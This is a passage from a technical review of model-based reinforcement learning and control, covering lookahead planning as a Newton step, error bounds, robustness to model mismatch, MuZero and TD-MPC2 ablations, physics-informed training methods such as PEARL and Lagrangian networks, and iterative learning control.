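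The solver times also exclude simulating the policy's path, which took 11.56 milliseconds in Python. Ghezzi and colleagues expect compiled code to be at least ten times faster. With a tenfold speedup, simulation and solving would together take about 2.3 milliseconds, still longer than MPC took without the policy, although the controller can do much of this work before the next measurement arrives. A bigger limitation for safety is that the controller and the simulator use the same equations, as in the accelerator test.

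### Lookahead as a Newton step

In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2024) applies Newton's method to the value function instead of the path. He uses this to explain why AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go, plays much better when it searches ahead than when it uses only its trained network.

A system with one state variable shows the argument. Let

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t,$$

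with a cost of $x^2+u^2$ at each step and no discounting. The lowest possible total cost from state $x$ has the form $Kx^2$, where $K$ satisfies

$$K=F(K)=1+\frac{K}{1+K}.$$

The positive solution is $K^*=1.618$. Suppose offline training gives the poor estimate $K=3$. One-step lookahead chooses $u$ to minimise

$$x^2+u^2+3(x+u)^2,$$

which gives $u=-0.75x$. Each step then leaves a quarter of the previous state, so the total cost coefficient is

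$$\frac{1+0.75^2}{1-0.25^2}=1.667.$$

The estimate was wrong by 1.382, but the resulting controller costs only 0.049 more than the optimum.

Newton's method gives the same number. At $K=3$, $F$ has value 1.75 and slope $1/16$. Replacing $F$ with its tangent gives $K=1.75+(K-3)/16$, whose solution is 1.667. The two calculations agree because fixing the controller at $u=-0.75x$ makes the cost equation linear in $K$, and the resulting line is the tangent to $F$ at $K=3$, the estimate for which that controller is best.

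Two-step lookahead applies $F$ once, which improves the estimate from 3 to 1.75, and then takes the Newton step. The resulting controller has a cost of 1.619. Bertsekas concludes that the search at deployment matters more than the quality of the offline training. He also argues that the planner must compute the first step accurately but can approximate later steps, because they only improve the starting point for the Newton step.

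The direction of the error matters, though. An estimate of 0.1 is about as far from 1.618 as 3 is, but it gives too little weight to future costs. One-step lookahead then chooses $u=-0.091x$, for a total cost of 5.81. A second step of lookahead reduces the cost to 1.650. With an estimate of 0, one-step lookahead chooses $u=0$ and the total cost is infinite.

If the value estimate is the exact value of a stable policy, lookahead with an exact model never does worse than that policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that this guarantee does not extend to an arbitrary value estimate. A trained value network usually falls between these two cases because it only approximates a policy's value.

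### How far lookahead reduces a value error

There is also a bound that holds when the estimate is far from the solution. Suppose rewards have a discount factor $\gamma$ and the value estimate is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ in any state. One-step lookahead may underrate the best action by $\gamma\varepsilon$ and overrate another by the same amount, so one decision can lose up to $2\gamma\varepsilon$. Adding up these losses over all future steps gives $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, the one-step bound in *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025). Each extra step of lookahead with an exact model first shrinks the value error by a factor of $\gamma$, so for $\ell$ steps

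$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi_\ell}(s)\ \le\ \frac{2\gamma^{\ell}}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon.$$

When $\gamma=0.99$, the factor multiplying $\varepsilon$ is 198 for one step, 194 for three steps and 73 for a hundred. It doesn't fall below 1 until 528 steps. The bound is therefore a weak argument for planning three steps ahead. The Newton argument better explains why short lookahead can work so well, but it requires an estimate reasonably close to the truth. Both arguments assume an exact model.

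*TD-M(PC)$^2$* also gives a bound for an inexact one:

$$\text{reward lost}\ \le\ \frac{2\gamma^{H}\varepsilon+2C+p}{1-\gamma^{H}}.$$

The loss is relative to the best possible policy. $C$ is the effect, over the whole horizon, of the largest model error in any state, and $p$ is the loss from an imperfect search. The denominator contains $\gamma^H$ because the proof in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) is for a planner that carries out all of each plan before making another.

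A longer horizon reduces the effect of the value error but gives the model error more steps to accumulate. The bound is useful for thinking about this tradeoff, but it rarely gives a usable number because it measures model error by the total variation distance between probability distributions. If the real system and the model are both deterministic, this distance is at its maximum even when a prediction is wrong by only a millimetre.

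### When the real system differs from the model

The same one-variable example shows the effect of a wrong model. Let the real system be $x_{t+1}=x_t+bu_t$, while the planner still assumes $b=1$. Suppose also that the estimate of 3 is the exact cost of a cautious trained policy, $u=-0.191x$, when $b=1$. The table gives the real cost coefficients.

| Controller | $b=1$ | $b=2$ | $b=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
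| Cautious policy alone | 3.000 | 1.677 | 1.268 |
| One-step lookahead, assuming $b=1$ | 1.667 | 2.083 | Diverges |
| Two-step lookahead, assuming $b=1$ | 1.619 | 1.518 | 8.10 |
| Unlimited lookahead, assuming $b=1$ | 1.618 | 1.464 | 5.11 |
| One-step lookahead with the correct $b$ | 1.667 | 1.220 | 1.105 |
| Optimum | 1.618 | 1.207 | 1.101 |

One-step lookahead nearly halves the policy's cost when the model is right, but it performs worse than the policy alone when the actuator is twice as strong as the model assumes. When the actuator is three times as strong, each step with lookahead multiplies the state by −1.25 and the system diverges, although the policy alone would have worked well.

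Looking further ahead helps in this example, but it cannot correct the model's error. As the horizon grows, the planner approaches the best controller for the wrong system, which has a cost of 5.11 when $b=3$. Correcting $b$ helps much more, even with one-step lookahead and the old estimate of 3.

The trained policy is not always the safer choice. The aggressive policy $u=-1.309x$ also costs 3 when $b=1$, but it diverges when $b=2$. A planner that receives only the value estimate would choose $u=-0.75x$ for either policy and keep the system stable. Planning at deployment can therefore replace a cautious policy or an aggressive one.

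Bertsekas recommends updating the model and simulating the old policy in it to get a new value estimate. In his example, the cost is $x^2+0.5u^2$ and the policy is optimal when the control coefficient $b$ is 2. If $b$ rises to 4, his formulas give a cost of 3.03 for the old policy, 1.031 for one-step lookahead and 1.030 for the optimum. He assumes that the controller learns the new $b$ before it next acts, but doesn't address how. On a real machine, identifying the change quickly may be the hardest part.

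### Planning for a worse future than the model predicts

An engineer who cannot identify the change can make the planner pessimistic. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) does this without retraining any networks. The method starts with an agent trained by model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which learns several dynamics models from the same experience and trains a policy partly on their predictions. The models were therefore already used in training, and only the correction is added at deployment.

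Their planner uses much the same search as TD-MPC2, starting from the trained policy, but it changes each predicted state before continuing. If the model predicts $\bar s'$, the planner uses

$$s'=\bar s'+\delta,\qquad \|\delta\|\le\rho,$$

where $\delta$ is the small shift that lowers the learned value most. It finds the shift with one to three gradient steps.

Suppose one action leads to a state with a value of 10 and another to a state with a value of 9. An ordinary planner chooses the first. But if the value around the first state can fall by 50 per unit of shift, and around the second by only 5, a shift of 0.06 could reduce the values to 7 and 8.7. The pessimistic planner therefore chooses the second action, giving up a little reward to limit the loss from a shift.

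A long pessimistic prediction can reach states that were not in the models' training data. Herremans and colleagues therefore compare the models' predictions and stop looking ahead when any two differ by more than a threshold.

They tested the method on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They changed Reacher's damping and gear ratio, and Hopper's torso mass and friction. Each test used agents from five training runs, with 20 episodes per agent. In every case, performance fell less with the pessimistic planner than with the original policy, including when two properties changed at once.

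The ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, are more informative. Without the stopping rule, the planner did worse than the uncorrected policy on Reacher. Planning without pessimism helped considerably on Reacher, but in many of the other tests the whole gain came from pessimism. Simply adding MPC to a trained policy therefore does not reliably make it robust.

The stopping rule also detects only one kind of model error. The models all learned from the original robot, so their predictions from a familiar posture may be nearly identical and still all be wrong for a heavier robot. The pessimistic shift has to cover that error, and its size needs careful tuning. On Hopper, performance was good for settings from 0.045 to 0.075 but worse at 0.12. Herremans and colleagues adjusted the shift and the threshold by hand until robustness stopped improving, which an engineer could not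 do without testing the changed robot in advance.

There is no formal guarantee of robustness either. The planner looks for shifts that are bad according to the original value function, which assumes that the robot will behave normally afterwards. Herremans and colleagues argue that a state from which the robot is bound to fall is bad whether or not that assumption holds. This is sensible for Hopper but won't hold for every task.

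Computation time is another obstacle for physical robots, which keep moving while the planner runs, whereas a simulator can wait. With a horizon of five, a Reacher decision took 0.014 to 0.024 seconds on the graphics processors tested, close to the 0.02 seconds between decisions in the simulation. With a horizon of 20, a Hopper decision took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds, but the robot needs a new action every 0.008 seconds. The listed Hopper settings use a horizon of 40, which would presumably take longer.

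### Planning in training and planning at test time

Planning may help by training a better policy or by choosing better actions after training. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "background planning" for the first, as opposed to decision-time planning. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these two effects in MuZero, a program that learns its own model and searches a tree of possible actions.

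Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero on eight tasks, including video games, puzzles, the board game Go and robot control, with ten training runs each. MuZero normally uses search to give the policy better actions to imitate, to collect training data, and to choose actions at test time. They switched these uses on separately and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

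| Where MuZero uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, with one-step lookahead for learning | 46.7% |
| Learning targets only | 68.5% |
| Collecting training data only | 66.7% |
| Both uses in training | 90.3% |
| Both uses in training, and at test time | 100% |

Search in training accounted for most of the improvement. Search at test time helped greatly in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link arm, but added little elsewhere. Using much more search at test time than in training lowered the median score by 4.7 percentage points. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator raised the median by only about 2 points.

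The learned values help explain this. Hamrick and colleagues also tried a search that expanded every action instead of following the policy's suggestions, and performance collapsed even with the real simulator. The value function was apparently unreliable for actions the policy rarely took, and the exhaustive search kept running into those errors.

They also trained agents on small sets of Pac-Man-like mazes and tested them on unfamiliar ones. Short searches with the learned model helped very slightly, but longer ones did harm. Search with the simulator helped more, but the agents still scored far below what they would have achieved if trained on the new mazes.

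This is good evidence about MuZero, but none of the five variants plans only at test time. In the last variant, the policy had already learned from the search, so planning had less to add. The experiment therefore does not show how much planning would help a policy trained entirely without it.

Planning at deployment does not always improve a trained policy. Chang and colleagues recently compared TD-MPC2 with MR.Q, a model-free method that learns to predict the next state only to build a useful internal description of the task. They added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2. Planning improved TD-MPC2 on 12 of 17 tasks but made MR.Q worse on 16 of 17, although MR.Q's model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's.

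They trace the harm to overestimated values. The planner chose the actions during data collection, but the learning algorithm still evaluated the policy's actions, which appeared less often in the data. Errors in the estimated values of those actions went uncorrected, much as in offline reinforcement learning, and the planner then favoured sequences that ended in states with overestimated values.

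The remedy is to train ten value functions and use the lowest estimate, in both learning and planning. On HumanoidBench tasks with robot hands, the average score was 0.31 for MR.Q without planning, 0.38 with ordinary planning and 0.58 with the full remedy, which included a few smaller changes. On the DeepMind Control Suite, however, the planner with the full remedy scored 0.81, slightly below the 0.84 that MR.Q reached without planning.

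These planners were also used during training, so the result is only indirect evidence about adding one to a finished policy. A planner added after training can't distort the training data, but it can still steer the agent toward states whose value is overestimated. If the trained agent already has more than one value estimate, using the lowest would be a reasonable precaution.

Goh and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect at deployment. They ran trained TD-MPC2 agents with the planner and with the policy alone, then repeated the tests with noise in the measurements and actions, sudden kicks, altered gravity and sustained forces, all applied together.

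| Tasks | Planner, normal | Policy alone, normal | Planner, disturbed | Policy alone, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl (average return) | 820 | 560 | 616 | 390 |
| Meta-World (success) | 84% | 82% | 51% | 49% |
| MyoSuite (success) | 40% | 18% | 40% | 17% |
| ManiSkill2 (success) | 65% | 48% | 66% | 63% |

Planning at deployment clearly helped TD-MPC2 on DMControl, a collection of locomotion and manipulation tasks, and on the simulated muscles of MyoSuite. This result may differ from MuZero's partly because MuZero, unlike TD-MPC2, trains its policy to imitate its search.

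However, the planner did not make the agents much less sensitive to disturbance. On DMControl, disturbed agents kept 75% of their normal return with the planner and 70% without it. Most of the planner's advantage was already present without disturbance. On Meta-World, planning made almost no difference with or without disturbance.

Goh and colleagues also reduced computation time by using the planner selectively. They trained a small network to imitate the planner and let it act in familiar states. In unfamiliar states, a supervisor called the full planner. Like the later accelerator supervisor, it used Mahalanobis distance. In normal DMControl runs, one setting of this system had a return of 785 at 6.5 milliseconds per step, compared with 820 at 27.3 milliseconds for constant planning. Under disturbance, the supervisor called the planner on 45% of steps, up from 18% in normal runs, and the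 return was 586, compared with 616 for constant planning.

The supervisor hands control to the planner in the states where the learned model is likely to have the least data. The simulated tests suggest the model remained useful under these disturbances. But like the accelerator's detector, this supervisor can miss a change that leaves the state looking normal. Even if it called the planner, the planner would still use the old dynamics for its predictions.

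## Physics-informed reinforcement learning: the model in training

A planner uses its model at every step of operation. Most physics-informed reinforcement learning instead uses the model to train a policy, which then runs without it. The policy chooses each action with a single pass through a network, so the model used in training can be far too slow to run on the real machine.

### Where physics enters training

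Banerjee and colleagues define the field broadly, as any use of physical structure, prior knowledge or physical variables in learning a policy. The physics can be as simple as an extra input. In one cruise-control system they describe, the policy also receives a "jam-avoiding distance" based on desired speeds and accelerations, and the cars collide less often. More commonly, researchers use physics to generate experience, compute the gradient of the return, or design the reward or the structure of a network.

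Dyna, which Sutton introduced in 1990, uses the model's predictions, $\hat s_{t+1}=\hat f(s_t,a_t)$, as extra training data. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes a maze that Dyna learned in 62,000 steps of real experience, compared with 531,000 for ordinary Q-learning, though Dyna needed about six times as much computation.

The gradient of the return shows how to change the policy to earn more reward. Model-free methods estimate it from many noisy trials, but a differentiable model allows a direct calculation:

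$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_t\left(\frac{\partial r_t}{\partial a_t}+\lambda_{t+1}^{\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}\right)\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial\theta}.$$

Here $J$ is the total reward and $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The first term in the brackets is the action's effect on the immediate reward. The second is its effect on the next state, multiplied by the adjoint $\lambda_{t+1}$, which measures how much all later reward changes with that state.

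A reward can itself be a physical quantity. To calm a simulated turbulent flow, Liu and Wang use

$$r=-\frac{1}{Tl}\int_0^T\!\!\int_0^l\left(u_{xx}^2+u_x^2+u\,q\right)dx\,dt,$$

where $u$ is the state of the flow, $q$ is the forcing from the actuators, $l$ is the length of the domain and $T$ is the length of a control step. The subscripts denote derivatives with respect to position. The integral adds up the energy the flow dissipates and the power it takes in. On the real system, this reward doesn't depend on a dynamics model. But when a model generates the transitions, as in Liu and Wang's algorithm, the reward comes from predicted states and inherits their errors.

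Physics can also determine the structure of a network. In *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh and Ravindran (2022) use a Lagrangian neural network, which computes the acceleration of a robot's joints as

$$\ddot q=M(q)^{-1}\big(\tau-C(q,\dot q)\,\dot q-G(q)\big),\qquad M=LL^{\top}.$$

Here $q$ is the vector of joint positions and $\tau$ is the vector of motor torques. One network learns $L$, which gives the mass matrix $M = LL^{\top}$, and another learns the potential energy, which gives the gravity term $G$. The term containing $C$ covers centripetal and Coriolis forces and follows from $M$. Because of the form of $M$, the kinetic energy cannot be negative, even where the network has no data.

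### Liu and Wang's algorithm

Liu and Wang (2021) put physics into the model that generates the practice data. Their algorithm repeats the following steps.

1. The policy acts in the real environment for an episode, and the algorithm stores the transitions.
2. A dynamics network trains on these transitions to reduce the data loss, which is its average prediction error.
3. If the data loss is below a threshold, the network generates more transitions using the current policy's actions.
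4. The network trains on generated states and actions to reduce the physics loss, which measures how badly its predictions violate the governing equations.
5. The policy trains on a mixture of real and generated transitions with TD3, a model-free algorithm that builds on DDPG.

For one transition, the physics loss is

$$L_E=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|\frac{d\tilde s_i}{dt}-F(\tilde s_i,a_i)\right\|,$$

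where $\tilde s_1,\dots,\tilde s_N$ are predicted states between one control step and the next, and $F$ is the known equation of motion. Suppose the equation is $\dot x=-x$ and the network predicts that $x$ falls from 1 to 0.95 in 0.1 seconds. The predicted rate of change is −0.5, but the equation gives −1, so the violation is 0.5. This calculation doesn't need a measurement of the true next state, so the network can train on states that the real system has never visited.

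Liu and Wang tested the algorithm on four simulated systems. Two were the cart-pole and a pendulum. The others were Burgers' equation, which describes a simple viscous flow, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic system that researchers use as a stand-in for turbulence. The table shows how many interactions with the environment the algorithm needed to reach a given score, as a share of what two other learners needed.

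| System | Compared with Dyna without physics | Compared with model-free TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 45.2% | 9.7% |
| Pendulum | About the same | TD3 did not reach the score |
| Burgers' equation | 65% | 46.7% |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation | Model never accurate enough to use | 30.2% |

On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the network trained only on data never met the accuracy threshold, so it generated no practice data and its learner was identical to the model-free one. With the physics loss, the same network met the threshold, and the trained policy calmed the flow within about 200 control steps. This is the best evidence for the method, because the model was usable only with the physics loss.

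On the pendulum, the physics loss was partly wrong because the simulator caps the angular velocity at 8 and the equation in the loss has no cap. The network with the physics loss was less accurate on average than the one without it, although it did better far from the training data. In the other three tests, the simulator solved the same equations that the loss enforced, so they don't show how much an error in the equations would matter.

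An engineer who knows the equations completely could generate practice data with an ordinary solver, but Liu and Wang did not compare their method with that option. The network should be more useful when a solver is too slow or when only part of the physics is known. The measured savings are somewhat uncertain because the spread on the learning curves shows variation across test episodes, not across repeated training runs.

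Liu and Wang stopped using the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky model once the average return passed −55 and finished training on the real environment alone. By then, errors in the model limited progress more than a shortage of data did. They expect the model-free learner to catch up eventually, so the model speeds up training but does not improve the final result.

### How prediction errors compound

To generate a long rollout, the model has to predict from its own predictions. Suppose each prediction is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, and the real system multiplies the distance between two nearby states by at most $L$ per step. The error $e_h$ after $h$ steps then satisfies

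$$e_{h+1}\le L\,e_h+\varepsilon,\qquad e_H\le \varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1}).$$

After 16 steps, the bound is about $8\varepsilon$ when $L=0.9$, $16\varepsilon$ when $L=1$ and $87\varepsilon$ when $L=1.2$. In practice, $\varepsilon$ may also grow over these steps, because predicted states can drift from the training data.

Liu and Wang compared rollouts of 3, 8, 40 and 120 steps on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The model's predictions stayed close to the true flow for 8 steps but were far off by 40. Rollouts of 8 steps produced the best policy. Policies trained on rollouts of 40 or more steps remained hard to improve even after training switched to the real environment. Further training in the real environment may therefore be slow to correct errors that a policy has learned from the model.

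Training also makes errors worse by selecting for them. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the model's estimate of each action's value is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The action with the highest estimate will seem better than it is by about 1.5 on average. A learning algorithm makes such choices repeatedly, so the policy drifts towards states and actions whose value the model overestimates. If a faulty model lets a pendulum gain energy from a rapid wobble, the policy may learn to wobble instead of swinging up properly. An accuracy threshold is only a partial defence, because it applies to the average error on data already collected, and the policy may reach states and actions outside that data.

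Physics reduces these errors, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) found in *Stealing That Free Lunch* that accurate predictions don't guarantee good learning. They compared MBPO with SAC, the model-free algorithm that MBPO is built on. MBPO learned faster than SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection. On 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine, MBPO generally did worse than SAC, and on six of them it never improved on a random policy.

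The learned models had no built-in physics and were often poor. In the hopping tasks, their errors were larger than the quantities they were predicting. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil therefore replaced the learned model with the simulator on six tasks, including some where MBPO had failed. MBPO could then learn on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six it still did not consistently match SAC's efficiency. Periodically resetting the policy and value networks helped on some tasks, but SAC with the same resets usually did better.

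MBPO makes 20 learning updates per real step, compared with one for SAC, and up to 95% of each training batch is generated data. With the learned models, its value estimates diverged badly. A perfect simulator reduced the divergence but did not make MBPO reliably competitive, so part of the problem is how the algorithm learns from generated data. A physics loss can at best make a learned model as accurate as a perfect simulator, so this result limits how much adding more physics can help.

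### Where a more accurate model helps

Ramesh and Ravindran tested directly whether a better model produces a better policy. They trained policies by differentiating through 16-step rollouts, using either an ordinary network or the Lagrangian network as the model, and compared both with SAC. The seven simulated tasks ranged from a two-link arm reaching for a target to carts and robots that had to balance up to three linked poles.

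For each task, they measured how quickly nearby trajectories separate. If two states start a distance $\delta_0$ apart and are $\delta_t$ apart at time $t$, the Lyapunov exponent is

$$\frac1t\ln\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_0}.$$

A positive exponent means small errors grow exponentially. Ramesh and Ravindran used the largest exponent, averaged over the trained policies and measured only until the robot reached its goal. The other columns give average returns out of a possible 1,000.

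| Task | Exponent | Ordinary network | Lagrangian network | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | −0.01 | 943 | 943 | 943 |
| Pendulum | −0.08 | 787 | 787 | 787 |
| Cart, one pole | −0.16 | 899 | 900 | 897 |
| Cart, two poles | 0.32 | 786 | 828 | 802 |
| Acrobot (two links) | 0.43 | 765 (failed) | 912 | 818 |
| Acro-3-bot (three links) | 0.62 | 740 (failed) | 929 | 854 |
| Cart, three poles | 0.81 | 757 (failed) | 917 | 759 |

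On the pendulum, the Lagrangian network's prediction error was about 30 times smaller than the ordinary network's, but the returns were the same. Accuracy affected the return only on the four tasks with positive exponents. The Lagrangian version needed less data on every task. On the four harder ones, it used 500,000 steps, compared with 2 million for the ordinary network and 10 million for SAC.

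This result can help an engineer decide how much effort to put into a model. A rough model may be enough if feedback from the policy pulls nearby trajectories together, but it may prevent the policy from learning the task at all if they separate quickly. Seven tasks are too few to establish a threshold, though, and the harder tasks also have fewer motors than joints, which makes them difficult for other reasons.

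The robots had no friction and never touched anything, conditions that suit this Lagrangian network unusually well. Its equation has no friction term, so training it on more data from a real robot with stiff joints would not make it predict friction correctly. Ramesh and Ravindran plan to add friction and contact in later work.

### PEARL: differentiating through the dynamics

PEARL, from July 2026, uses the equations to compute the gradient rather than to generate extra data for a model-free algorithm. In *Physics-enhanced reinforcement learning for real-time optimal control of dynamical systems*, Tomasetto, Botteghi and colleagues (2026) train its policy in a simulator that returns the derivatives of each step as well as the next state.

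The adjoint in the gradient formula runs backwards in time. For a policy $\pi$ it satisfies

$$\lambda_t=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial s_t}\right)^{\!\top}\lambda_{t+1}+\left(\frac{\partial r_t}{\partial s_t}+\frac{\partial r_t}{\partial a_t}\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial s_t}\right)^{\!\top}.$$

Each step back multiplies the adjoint by another set of derivatives. Over 1,000 steps, a factor of 1.01 per step grows to about 21,000, and a factor of 0.99 shrinks to 0.00004. Gradients over a long episode can therefore explode or vanish even when every derivative is exact.

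PEARL avoids this by updating the policy after every 16 steps. Such a short window would normally leave out all later reward, so PEARL trains a second network to estimate the adjoint at the end of each window and uses the equation above to carry that estimate back through the 16 steps. An earlier method, short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), estimates the value of the final state and differentiates that estimate. Tomasetto and colleagues point out that a network can estimate values well and still have the wrong slope. They therefore train their network directly on the slope, with targets computed from the dynamics.

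In the first of two simulated tasks, a follower has to track a leader that drifts in two swirling currents. The follower can push itself at up to 0.2 in each direction, but the current reaches at least 0.31, so it can't simply swim straight to the leader. Each policy trained for 1,500 episodes of 1,000 steps. Tomasetto and colleagues compared PEARL with the model-free algorithms PPO and TD3, with SHAC, and with plain differentiation over the whole episode or over short windows.

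PEARL earned the highest rewards. PPO and TD3 did reasonably well when the reward depended smoothly on the distance to the leader, but failed when the reward was close to zero except near the leader. Differentiating over the whole episode failed because the gradients exploded, and differentiating over short windows without an estimate of later reward gave short-sighted policies.

The second task replaces the follower with a cloud of particles, such as a pollutant. The state has 2,145 values, and the policy sets 4,290 control values at each of 100 steps. PPO and TD3 learned nothing useful because their random exploration made the simulation numerically unstable. PEARL's controls were smooth after the first few updates. SHAC did much better with PEARL's network design than with its own and came close to PEARL during training. The network design therefore accounts for part of PEARL's improvement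 over the original SHAC.

Tomasetto and colleagues plot the rewards without listing them and evaluate each policy on only ten episodes, so PEARL's advantage is hard to quantify. They argue that PEARL is efficient because the number of updates needed to reach a tolerance $\epsilon$ is proportional to $1/\epsilon$ with exact gradients and $1/\epsilon^2$ with noisy ones. This argument doesn't strictly apply to PEARL, since a network estimates part of its gradient. PEARL also needs a differentiable simulator of the whole system. Both tasks use the same simulator for training and testing, so the results show that PEARL learns efficiently when the physics is right, but they don't test the effect of model error.

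### Real trajectories, approximate directions

A model that predicts badly can still help improve a system's commands, because its derivatives may be accurate. If its predictions are always 5 cm too far to the left, for example, its derivatives are exact. The University of Minnesota's *Learning from Reality Without Giving Up the Model* describes a method that relies on this, called gradient-based reprogrammable iterative learning control (GRILC). The real system carries out a sequence of commands while sensors record what happens. The model then provides only the direction in which to change the commands before the next attempt.

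Iterative learning control is an established way to improve a repeated task. A basic update, which *Hybrid Systems, Iterative Learning Control, and Non-minimum Phase* (2021) gives for a general model, is

$$u_{k+1}=u_k+\eta\,\hat G^{\top}e_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the whole sequence of commands in attempt $k$, $e_k$ is the measured error, and $\hat G$ is the model's derivative of the outcome with respect to the commands. A smaller step size $\eta$ makes convergence more likely when the model is wrong, but also slower.

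The advantage is easy to see in a system with one command. Let the state go from 1 to $x=1+bu$, with a cost of $x^2+u^2$, and let the model assume $b=1$. Planning entirely in the model gives $u=-0.5$. The alternative is to measure $x$ after each attempt and use the model only for the slope, so that

$$u_{k+1}=u_k-\eta\,(u_k+x_k).$$

If $\eta$ is small enough, this settles at $u=-1/(1+b)$. The table shows the real costs.

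| Real value of $b$ | Best possible cost | Planning in the model | Real attempts, model's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1.25 | 0.08 |

Vemula, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Iterative Learning Control*, prove a similar result for linear systems with quadratic costs. Iterative learning control and planning in the model have similar worst-case bounds when the model error is small, but when it is large, the bound for planning has extra terms that grow with the square of the error. Their simulations of a pendulum with the wrong mass and a drone in wind showed the same pattern.

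The proof requires the model's directions to broadly agree with the real ones. In the example, this means $b$ must not be negative. As with adaptive control, the sign matters more than the size. If $b=-0.5$, the procedure settles at $u=-2$ with a cost of 8, although doing nothing would give a cost of only 1.

According to the University of Minnesota, GRILC still worked in simulated car races when the model had very large errors in mass and inertia, and it compared well with MPC. On a real one-tenth-scale car, it found progressively faster trajectories and cut corners more aggressively. But every attempt must start from the same state.

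A later method, presented in *Adaptive Trajectory Database Learning for Nonlinear Control with Hybrid Gradient Optimization* (Tseng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), removes this restriction with a database of trajectories. The database initially holds trajectories optimised in the approximate model. For each new task, the system retrieves a relevant trajectory, runs it, improves it with GRILC and stores the result. It judges relevance with a learned measure that balances how close a trajectory's starting point is to the new task's against how much recent experience supports the trajectory. In tests on a pendulum, a car and a drone, the method came close to the optimum within hundreds of runs, which can be orders of magnitude fewer than reinforcement learning needs.

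These methods tolerate model error better than training inside the model does, but they learn on the real system. Each attempt takes time and may cause damage, and the model isn't used to check it beforehand. They also refine trajectories between runs instead of producing one frozen policy, so they only partly belong with the other systems here.

### When the physics changes after training

Fewer interactions can make training on real equipment safer. If the cart-pole saving carried over to hardware, a machine would need about a tenth as many trials, with less wear and fewer chances to crash. Smooth early controls like PEARL's would also strain a real actuator less than random exploration. However, Liu and Wang, Ramesh and Ravindran, and Tomasetto and colleagues trained only in simulation, where a failed trial does no physical damage. They showed savings in data but did not measure whether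 accidents would fall.

After deployment, the policy cannot detect a change in the physics unless someone adds a way to do so. Comparing a model's predictions of the next state with the measurements could reveal a growing difference, but the model was used only in training.

One reply is that a policy trained over a range of physical parameters may work without detecting the change. Take the system $x_{t+1}=x_t+bu_t$ from earlier. The fastest policy for $b=1$ is $u=-x$, which becomes unstable at $b=2$. If training covers every $b$ from 0.5 to 2.5 and minimises the worst-case error, the best linear policy is about $u=-0.67x$, which is stable up to $b=3$. This policy is slower at $b=1$, where it leaves a third of the error after each step and $u=-x$ leaves none. At $b=3.5$ the broader policy also fails, again without warning.

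The randomised Pendubot policy described earlier supports this reply, although it also needed L1 adaptation to handle the heaviest load. PEARL's ability to handle many "scenario parameters" is weaker support than it sounds, because these parameters are the leader's positions, which the policy receives as inputs, and the strength and rhythm of the current never change.

*Adaptive Variants of Optimal Feedback Policies* (Lopez and Slotine, 2021) combines a policy learned for a nominal system with adaptation during operation, to handle unknown parameters within a known range. A simpler option is to keep the training model as a monitor that compares each predicted state with the measured one and raises an alarm when they differ for too long. The monitor would not change the policy's actions, so a wrong prediction could cause a false alarm but not a bad command. An engineer would need to record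 the model's errors before deployment so that the monitor could distinguish a real change from errors already present in training.

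## Controllers that use the physics model in both phases

A controller can continue to use the physics model to choose actions after training. PhIHP and its successor RT-HCP use it to plan, with help from a trained policy. Phy-DRL instead adds the policy's output to that of a fixed controller derived from the model.

### An equation with a learned residual

PhIHP, the hybrid planner of *Physics-Informed Model and Hybrid Planning for Efficient Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning*, starts from an equation that is nearly right. A pendulum with friction moves according to

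$$\ddot\theta=c_1\sin\theta+c_2a+c_3\dot\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle and $a$ is the motor torque. The engineer supplies the first two terms, for gravity and torque, and leaves out the third, for friction. A small neural network learns what is missing, so the full model is

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=F_p(s,a)+F_r(s,a),$$

where $F_p$ is the known equation and $F_r$ is the network, called the residual. A numerical solver follows this sum over one time step to predict the next state.

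The data alone do not determine how to divide the motion between the equation and the network, because the network could cancel out the equation and learn all of the motion. Training therefore minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, $\frac1\lambda\|F_r\|$, on the size of the residual. After each pass through the data, $\lambda$ grows in proportion to the remaining error, so the penalty weakens if the equation can't explain the data.

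The method has three stages.

1. The controller tries random actions, fits the model to the results, and then collects more data by planning with the model. It repeats the fitting and planning several times.
2. TD3 trains a policy and a value function entirely on trajectories generated by the model, whereas Liu and Wang mixed generated data with real data.
3. At deployment, a planner draws 20 action sequences from the policy and 200 at random, scores them with the model, and refines the search over three rounds. Like TD-MPC2's planner, it looks only a few steps ahead (here three to six) and relies on the value function after that.

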